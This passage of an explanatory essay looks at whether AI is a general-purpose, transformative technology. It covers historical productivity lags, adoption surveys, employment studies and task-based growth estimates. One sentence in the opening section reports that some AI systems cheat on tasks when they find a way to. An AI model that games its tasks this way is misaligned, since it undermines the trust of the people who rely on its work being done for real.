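# Transformative AI as a general-purpose technology: its economic potential and its dangers

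## What makes a technology general-purpose, and what would make AI transformative

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think AI could even bring a change as large as the industrial revolution, and they call such AI transformative AI. Many of them also fear that AI powerful enough to remake an economy could do harm on a similar scale, up to human extinction.

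Most current discussion concerns generative AI, which learns patterns from enormous collections of text, code, images and other data and produces new material of the same kinds. By late 2026 the leading systems can take a goal, plan the steps, carry them out on a computer and revise the plan when something fails, working alone or in teams of many copies. They regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They write most of the code at the companies that build them and do a growing part of the research there, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They are less dependable than these achievements suggest. A system that passes a hard examination may fail a reworded version of an easy question or misread a simple picture. Some systems cheat on tasks when they find a way to, and the robots they control still often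 fail at ordinary physical work.

### Why inventors and users wait for each other

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology does something so basic, like turning a shaft or processing a signal, that firms in most sectors need it. It can keep improving for decades, so it gets cheaper and better as it spreads. It also makes invention in other sectors more rewarding, which separates it from a merely popular product.

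*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this last property with the electric dynamo. In a steam-driven factory, belts carried power from the engine to the machines. Replacing the belts with wires and motors usually saved energy straight away. Motors also let owners put machines wherever the work required, but the new factory layouts were a second invention, which took decades to spread.

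That dependence creates a coordination problem. A better motor and a redesigned factory each make the other a more profitable investment, but each firm has to spend money before it sees what the other will do. Suppose a motor maker can spend 6 on a better motor, and a factory owner can spend 6 on a new layout. Either change alone creates 4 of extra value, both together create 20, and the two firms always split the value equally. A firm that invests alone receives 2 and so loses 4. If both invest, each receives 10 and gains 4. Neither will invest unless it is confident that the other will too, so both may hold back even though both would gain if they both invested.

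Confidence solves only part of the problem. Suppose the motor maker later sees an improvement that would cost 6 and create 10 in value. Its half would be 5, so it declines, even though the improvement is worth more than it costs. Underinvestment gets worse with hundreds of user sectors. Each sector's inventions enlarge the market for motors and so encourage better motors, which help all the other sectors, but no sector counts that help when it decides what to spend. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary market dealings between the two sides may produce innovation that is "too little, too late". A big customer can get investment started by committing to buy early, as the US armed forces and NASA did with the first integrated circuits.

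Suppliers of AI are investing ahead of demand. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of irreversible spending on data centres and power generation, based on a forecast of massive demand. They note that similar forecasts caused substantial damage in the past when they proved wrong. Most of the hesitation is among firms that would have to reorganise to get much out of AI.

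### AI against the three criteria

Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use diffusion, and they distinguish it from what the technology can do. A task is called exposed if AI could do it or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it yet. Drafting a discharge letter, for example, is an exposed task even in hospitals where doctors still type each one.

Many firms and workers have used AI, but its use is uneven. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, roughly 17 per cent used AI in March 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey the previous November, 88 per cent did. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to sampling, because the census sample represents all US firms, very few of which are large, while McKinsey's respondents come mainly from big corporations. Half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.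 McKinsey also found in 2025 that more than 80 per cent of firms with generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Baily and colleagues thought wide use was the hardest of the three criteria to argue that AI had met, and the 2026 figures leave room for that doubt.

They found the case for further invention somewhat stronger. Their examples include conversational interfaces such as ChatGPT, assistants inside office and programming software, toolkits that connect AI models to robots, and a new way of designing products, in which the designer sets up a system to generate many valid designs rather than drawing a single one. A sceptic could object that much of this list comes from the software industry and consists of better ways to access the model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion requires invention in the sectors that use the technology, like the factory's new layout.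 There are fewer examples of this, though hospitals have begun to rebuild their record-keeping around AI and electricity companies are trying it in grid control rooms.

AI easily meets the criterion of continued improvement. Baily and colleagues look for gains at constant cost, because a company that gets a better model by spending ten times as much has not become more productive. They find that better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. Chips improved too. A $349 graphics chip in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 chip in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, so the price of each trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to about $20.

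The four economists called the case for AI as a general-purpose technology "compelling" in September 2025 and the evidence "suggestive" in the spring of 2026. In June 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues wrote in *Generative AI* of "clear signs", but added that the productivity gains would take a long time to arrive. These shifts are understandable because they are classifying a technology by its features, which can give grounds to expect a productivity gain without showing that one has happened.

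### Inventions in the method of invention

The same economists also use the term "invention in the method of invention" for an invention that makes research itself more efficient. Their example is the compound microscope, which dates from about 1620. It let naturalists see what nobody had seen before, which led to discoveries for centuries, though it was of no direct use to weavers or millers of the time.

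Technologies in this category can raise growth for longer than an invention like the light bulb. If good lighting made every worker 5 per cent more productive and took ten years to reach every workplace, growth would run about half a percentage point faster for those ten years. Workers would then remain 5 per cent more productive, but growth would return to its old rate. A tool that lowers the cost of research increases the flow of new inventions, so growth can stay higher for as long as the extra discoveries keep coming.

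An invention in the method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Hybrid corn is the classic example. Breeders acquired a procedure for producing new varieties suited to each region, but *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) points out that the procedure works only for corn. Some technologies belong to both categories. Baily and colleagues include printing, the computer and the internet in their historical lists of each.

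Their evidence that generative AI belongs to both categories mostly concerns its use. Scientists and programmers account for a far larger share of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude than of employment. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI together with research or discovery when they spoke to investors. AI-related patents settled at a level 50 per cent higher after 2018, though that figure reflects the invention of AI more than its use in inventing other things. None of these figures measures discoveries per researcher, which is what the definition concerns.

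Researchers also disagree about how deeply AI can contribute to science. One group trained a model on the board game Othello without giving it the rules, and it still made legal moves in positions outside its training data. The group took this as a sign that the model had formed an internal picture of the game. Critics replied that it had learned a collection of separate rules of thumb. If the critics are right about models in general, AI could speed up research without ever discovering a fundamental law.

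### What would count as transformative

The term transformative AI comes from philanthropy, where it had a practical job: deciding whether the subject deserved money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and gave two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change as large as the one that farming or industry brought, or larger. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

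- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

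The date in the second item matters because a threshold that counts "human tasks" without fixing a year would move as the economy changed. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) note in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks people did in 1800; people moved on to other tasks.

Karnofsky also distinguished transformative AI from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and from superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every domain. A system could lack many human abilities and still be transformative if it were good enough at, for example, generating and testing scientific hypotheses.

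Economists have preferred a threshold they can look up in the national accounts, and the usual candidate is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. An economy can produce more because people work longer or because they have more machines. TFP growth is what remains after subtracting both:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in hours worked)

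If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours by 1.5 per cent, and capital earns a third of income and labour the rest, then TFP has grown by 3 − 1 − 1, or 1 per cent. Some versions, including one set out by the research organisation RAND, also subtract improvements in the quality of labour. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called this residual "some sort of measure of our ignorance", though it is usually taken for technical progress.

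Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal now define AI as transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The long-run American average is roughly 1 per cent a year, so TFP would have to grow by at least 3 to 5 per cent a year. At those rates it would double in 14 to 23 years instead of 70. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list a stricter rival definition, which requires output to grow by at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial era. Output would then double in less than three years.

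A definition based on TFP growth is easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but it covers only growth. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarising work on measurement in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, acknowledge that the national accounts miss much of what AI provides, especially free digital services. A surveillance state that AI made permanent could satisfy Karnofsky's definition, which covers catastrophe as well as prosperity, without raising TFP.

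By either standard, a technology can be general-purpose without being transformative. The historical list in Baily and colleagues includes the three-masted sailing ship, the motor vehicle and lean production, which is hardly comparable to the invention of farming. The computer is a better test because it clearly meets all three criteria and we have data from its best years. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* compares the present with the boom of 1995 to 2004. A lasting rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent would leave income per person 7 per cent higher after a decade, which is substantial but "hardly unprecedented". It would increase the growth rate by about half, far short of tripling it.

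By this measure, the familiar comparison of AI with electricity is a modest claim. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places the effects people usually mean by it far below Karnofsky's threshold. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people misread its definition, and suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame. AI could also be transformative without being general-purpose, if it solved one decisive scientific problem but was of little use elsewhere.

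### Dual use, and two sizes of harm

A technology has dual use when the same knowledge or capability serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Ammonia is the standard example. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make it from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and Carl Bosch scaled up the method at the German company BASF, which opened its first ammonia plant in 1913. Manufacturers use ammonia to make nitrogen fertiliser, and crops grown with that fertiliser now feed close to half of humanity. Ammonia is also used to make nitric acid, which is needed to produce explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, synthetic ammonia kept its munitions factories running.

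Fertiliser and explosives can both be made from ammonia, and nearly all the difficulty lies in making the ammonia. Chemists already knew how to turn it into nitric acid before Haber began, so a government could not have had the fertiliser while keeping the hard part of the explosives secret. It could control who ran the acid plants and who filled the shells. Technologies differ greatly in how late the paths to their different uses diverge, and the later they do, the less anyone gains by restricting the knowledge itself.

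Harms also differ in size, and the most important distinction is between societal harm and existential risk. Societal harm is damage to many people or to the institutions they rely on, such as mass fraud, a long failure of the power grid, or unemployment that ruins a region. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition based on one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002. Under this definition, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people but were not existential catastrophes, because the survivors rebuilt.

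The available evidence also differs across this boundary. Researchers can measure societal harms by counting victims, court cases and insurance claims. Human extinction has never happened, so estimates of its likelihood have to rest on theory, smaller incidents, tests of what AI systems can do and tend to do, and the judgement of people who have studied them.

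## How long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and where AI stands

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. Economists who expect a lot from AI often cite those delays to explain why its effects are still small. They may be right, but a technology that is going to disappoint also has small effects early on, so the comparison needs care.

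### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam power added to the growth of British output per worker from 1760 to 1910. He used growth accounting, the method behind the TFP formula, and multiplied steam engines' share of national income by the growth in steam horsepower per worker. From 1800 to 1830 steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from steam engines was only about 0.4 per cent of national income, so this growth in horsepower contributed a little under 0.02 percentage points a year. Crafts then added the savings from steam power getting cheaper, which he put at zero for those three decades.

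Steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830, the period most people think of as the industrial revolution. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, with railways supplying about two-thirds of that. Crafts counted a delay of roughly 80 years after Watt's engine. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), the journal version of his paper, puts the peak about 100 years after the engine.

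Steam power, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, was slow to raise productivity in large part because of its price. In both 1800 and 1830, a horsepower of steam cost a textile mill near Manchester about £20 a year, so many owners kept their water wheels. High-pressure engines burned less than half as much coal for the same work, but they needed better boilers, which textile mills could not get until the 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost per horsepower had fallen to £8. Even then, a century after Watt, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most service businesses used hardly any.

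These figures omit spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries but that engine owners were not paid for. Crafts judged these spillovers negligible before 1850 and possibly much larger afterwards. Including them would make the peak higher but no earlier.

### Electric motors

In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison between computers and an earlier technology. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* repeats his starting point that in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, electricity lit 3 per cent of American homes and drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery.

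David's explanation was the slow redesign of factories, which David and Wright (1999) describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Most owners began with "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that ran a cluster of machines. This let them keep their existing plant, which still worked and which they would have lost money by scrapping. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have one storey and lighter walls, and owners could alter one department without stopping the rest. Workers, rather than the steam engine, now set the pace, and the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners therefore had to recruit, train and pay them differently.

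Electricity supplied just over half of the power in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause was probably something they had in common rather than a few lucky inventions.

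They had more in common than electricity, though. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. That gave every employer a reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and more expensive labour together. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used their comparison of industries to credit unit drive with 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's annual TFP growth, about half of the acceleration. Since manufacturing was roughly 30 per cent of the economy, that comes to about 0.7 points for the whole economy.

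### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.5 per cent from 1991 to 1995 and 2.4 per cent from 1996 to 2001. In later data used by the Economic Innovation Group, growth averaged nearly 3 per cent from 1995 to 2004. By the 2010s it was back to about 1.5 per cent.

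Crafts argued that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. He estimated that computers and communications equipment were already adding more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever had. The table combines the estimates from his two papers.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
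| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | of which 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The rows are not exactly comparable. Only the electricity rows include spillovers. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which they never did for steam engines, though Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds only about 0.2 points to the computer figures.

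More than two-fifths of the computer industry's contribution after 1995 came from greater efficiency in making the equipment, and the rest came from other businesses installing it. Total factor productivity for the whole economy grew by 1.2 per cent a year in that period, well short of the economists' threshold for transformative AI. The precedents are a good reason to expect a delay before AI raises productivity, but they give no reason to expect that it will then transform the economy.

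### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that part of the delay may be a measurement error.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce 1 unit a year. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its processes around AI. The remaining 90 produce 90 units, so measured output per worker falls from 1.00 to 0.90. The other 10 have produced a better way of working, but the accounts record only their wages. If they had spent the year building a warehouse worth 10 units, statisticians would have counted it as output, and productivity would have stayed at 1.00.

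The next year the ten return to their old jobs and the firm makes 106 units. Measured productivity rises by 18 per cent, from 0.90 to 1.06, although the true rise is 6 per cent. The redesign took 10 units' worth of work, and if such an investment must earn 20 per cent a year to be worthwhile, 2 of the 6 extra units are the return on it rather than technical progress. Statisticians who do not know about the redesign will credit all 6 to TFP. On a graph, measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

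Chad Syverson, one of the three economists, writes for the Economic Innovation Group that with other technologies the understatement of productivity could last well over a decade and add up to a double-digit percentage. He concludes that even if measured growth stayed slow while firms adopted AI widely, this would not show that AI was having no effect.

This accounting point is sound, but it makes the optimistic case hard to refute, because the first-year figures would have been the same if the ten workers had spent their year on a redesign that failed. US productivity growth has also risen since 2022, so there is no obvious dip at present. If spending on reorganisation is lowering measured growth, something else is more than offsetting it.

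### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous fortnight. The question originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7 per cent of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about any business function, and the share jumped to 17 per cent because of the new wording. It has since risen steadily, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census data, gives 24.6 per cent for the survey ending on 4 October 2026.

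The Bureau then changed the wording again because an executive order made it ask about "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new wording seems to have made little difference, since 25.0 per cent of firms said yes in the survey ending on 1 November. Firms have also adopted AI faster than they expected. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 per cent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months.

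The largest firms use AI most. Willison's averages for the surveys up to early October are 41 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23 per cent among those with fewer than five. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, whose results are compatible because they measure different things. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent of workers were at firms that used AI somewhere.

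How deeply firms use AI matters more for productivity than whether they use it at all, and most use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 per cent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Doubling what someone gets done with AI in that time would raise their output over a forty-hour week by less than 4 per cent. Nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

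Suppliers' records show AI use growing much faster than the number of users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on the accounts of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces. The amount of text the system produced for them rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025 it rose nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using it more. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would miss that half. Early-career staff sent many more messages than their seniors. All five researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and the volume of text is a poor guide to value, since longer answers are not necessarily more useful.

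Anthropic's usage index, which sorts conversations with Claude by job task, shows a narrower pattern, dominated by software development, technical writing and analysis (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

### Productivity so far

US productivity growth recently rose to 2.2 per cent a year, but the timing makes it hard to credit AI with the rise. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, when spending on AI was still small. Syverson points to another possible cause, the burst of new businesses and job changes that followed the pandemic, though he allows that AI may have begun to contribute since.

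Syverson also checked whether productivity had sped up most in the sectors that use AI most. He found a positive correlation, but it was so weak that he could not rule out chance. Retail is an exception to the pattern, with a large acceleration and little AI use. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is "thin statistical ice". Soto and colleagues, who also work at the Federal Reserve, sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, but all three groups' trends have been fairly steady, whereas a boost from AI should have widened the gap.

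The most recent official assessment is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026 by Carollo, Crane and colleagues. They conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth "appear[s] to be small so far" and that the recent pickup in growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the more capable systems of the autumn. They also think AI will probably eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity, and see no contradiction between the two views.

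Some economists read the figures differently. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports that Erik Brynjolfsson saw evidence in the aggregate figures that AI was raising productivity, and that Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economic adviser, had come to agree. But by November 2026 Furman was calling the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that the executives perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed, so managers' impressions do not settle how much AI has raised productivity. Controlled experiments have repeatedly found gains on particular tasks, but a firm whose programmers write code faster may still have to wait for others to test and approve it.

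### A building boom is not a productivity gain

AI's effect is much easier to see in investment than in productivity. Technology companies have spent heavily on data centres, and building them counts towards gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not anyone makes good use of them.

AI investment adds less to GDP than the headline sums imply, because GDP measures what a country produces and most of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on an American data centre and $80 million of that goes on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $80 million, and GDP rises by only $20 million. Soto and colleagues found that this happened throughout 2025 and early 2026. Spending on software and computers added meaningfully to growth, but imports cancelled much of the gain in the quarters when they surged.

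In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that data-centre construction had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. These are increases in the level of GDP, so if companies build as much next year as this year, construction will add nothing further to growth, and if they build less, it will reduce growth. Building more data centres does not in itself raise total factor productivity. A productivity gain would show up in the output of the data centres' customers.

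Britain's railways went through both stages. By 1855 the capital invested in them equalled 30 per cent of a year's GDP. Crafts estimates that railways added 0.16 percentage points to annual growth between 1830 and 1850, of which 0.14 came from the growing stock of track and trains and only 0.02 from running them more efficiently. Over the next twenty years the contribution from efficiency rose to 0.14 points, slightly more than that from new capital. Data centres could follow the same path, but during the first stage, railway lines that never paid off looked much the same to investors as those that did.

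### Jobs, and the dispute about young workers

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 about the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference. The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These percentages give a firm of five people as much weight as one of fifty thousand, so a few large employers could cut many jobs with little effect on the percentages. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more business functions were more likely to report job cuts.

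The more serious disagreement is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations by their exposure to AI, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of Americans. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13 per cent after late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The decline remained when the economists compared workers within the same firm and excluded technology companies, to account for 2022's rise in interest rates and software companies' earlier hiring spree.

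Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. The first version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of these workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, and the data were good enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Syverson cites the 2026 revision as part of his evidence that AI has so far had "remarkably little employment effect".

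Both findings could be correct. The American study measures exposure to AI and focuses on one age group, while the Danish study measures actual use and averages over workers of all ages, most of whom already had secure jobs. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the average earnings of everyone else may hardly change. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. The Danish result is evidence against the idea that using AI quickly changes most people's pay or hours. The American result is harder to interpret, because an occupation's exposure to AI may coincide with some other problem that began around the same time. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effect on the labour market as small and mixed.

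### Small effects and the size of what follows

In 1910, electric motors were spreading through American factories, but TFP there was growing by less than 1 per cent a year, and growth soon exceeded 5 per cent. Steam's contribution to British productivity growth was also tiny in 1830, but it peaked at only 0.38 percentage points. Economists could not have told from the early data that electricity would be followed by a much larger surge than steam, and there is no obvious reason why such data should be a better guide to AI.

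The list of precedents is biased because people study steam, electricity and computers for their success. Like them, supersonic passenger flight had no visible effect on productivity in its early years, but it never went on to have one.

The data show that AI has not yet transformed the economy. Its aggregate effects are small and most firms do not yet use it, so it cannot have tripled TFP growth. But existing business customers have increased their use several times over, which is evidence against the strongest sceptical position, that firms are only experimenting and will soon lose interest.

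The clearest difference between AI and electricity is how fast people adopted them. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans used AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The personal computer and the internet spread more slowly at a comparable stage, and electricity was in 3 per cent of homes after twenty years. But electricity needed power stations and wires to every building, whereas chatbots ran on phones and computers that people already owned. A fairer comparison is with the second half of electrification, when cheap power was available but owners still had to work out how to use it.

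For AI, that work is well under way in some places. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors. KPMG connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records on moving clients between software systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved around ninety minutes a day. Most of the effort went into deciding which of three million documents the assistant should have. Castellacci calls this co-invention, meaning that a firm invents a new use for a technology it did not create. Co-invention requires knowledge of the firm's own processes, so no supplier can do all of it, and it costs more when the use is more complex or unusual.

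Firms may reorganise faster for AI than they did for earlier technologies. Most of them rent AI from outside suppliers, as Baslandze and colleagues found, so they can try it without scrapping a factory. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but current AI systems can write much of the software that connects them to a firm's records. They can less easily decide who is responsible for an error, retrain a department or persuade a regulator, and those tasks may limit how fast firms reorganise even if the models keep improving quickly.

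Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most and least exposed to AI. Such a gap would be better evidence than the national average, which a recession or a construction boom can move for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI use keeps deepening for several years and the gap does not widen, the J-curve will become a much less convincing explanation, even though its arithmetic would allow for a longer delay.

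## Estimating AI's scale by adding up tasks

National productivity figures cannot yet show how much AI will eventually add, so economists also estimate it task by task. They judge how many work tasks AI can do or speed up, then add up the savings. Most near-term estimates use the same short formula, but two of the best-known results differ by a factor of ten.

### The formula and its limits

The version that other economists have copied comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*:

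TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

"Automating" here includes giving a worker an AI assistant. Acemoglu put exposed tasks at 20 per cent of GDP and expected AI to be worth using for 23 per cent of them. He put the average saving in labour costs at 27 per cent. AI saves the wages spent on a task but not the cost of the buildings and machines, so he also multiplied by labour's share of the cost, 53.5 per cent. The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, so AI would raise TFP by 0.66 per cent in total over ten years, about as much as American TFP normally grows in eight months.

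The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends $10 of every $100 on processing invoices, and AI lets it process the same invoices for $9. The freed dollar's worth of labour and equipment can make something else, so output rises by about 1 per cent, which is the task's share of spending (10 per cent) times the saving (10 per cent). Firms may also send more invoices, but if markets are efficient, this adds almost nothing for a small saving, because firms were already sending invoices up to the point where one more was barely worth its cost.

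The formula is inaccurate for large changes because the shares of spending shift. If the economy needs a fixed number of invoices, halving their cost saves $5 out of $100. Halving it again saves $2.50 out of $95, or 2.6 per cent, but a formula that still used the original share would count another 5 per cent. How the share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. When the elasticity is below one, the cheaper task is a poor substitute for the others, so its share shrinks and further cost cuts bring smaller gains. If it is above one, people buy so much more of the cheaper task that its share grows, and the formula underestimates the gains.

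### Where the tenfold gap comes from

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own readings of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this calculation with Acemoglu's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
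| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated whether a language model could greatly cut the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel used a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looked at the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks and found about 60 per cent of US work exposed. That study did not weight the work by its share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that exposed work made up a similar share of GDP. Another task-based study put exposure in rich countries at 18.5 per cent. The 60 per cent figure therefore reflects a broader definition of exposure more than better evidence. Using it in Acemoglu's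 calculation, with his other inputs unchanged, would triple his result to 2.0 per cent.

Both papers based their estimate of the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. At the costs of the time, this software would have paid for itself in 23 per cent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about half after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 per cent.

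The estimates of cost savings come from experiments with the first AI assistants. Acemoglu averaged a 40 per cent gain among professionals doing typical office tasks and a 14 per cent gain among customer-service staff. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 per cent, because its task was narrow. Aghion and Bunel included the programmers and used the customer-service gain after several months of practice, about 25 per cent.

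Aghion and Bunel got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when they varied all the inputs within the ranges they found in published studies. Industry-by-industry estimates mostly fall between the two headline figures. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covered 65 US industries and found gains of up to 0.9 points. They also found that the Baumol effect, in which slow-improving industries take up a growing share of spending and drag down the total, mattered little. A policy brief from SUERF, a European finance forum, projects larger gains for the United States and Britain than for Italy and Japan, where services such as finance make up less of the economy.

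### Which inputs have aged

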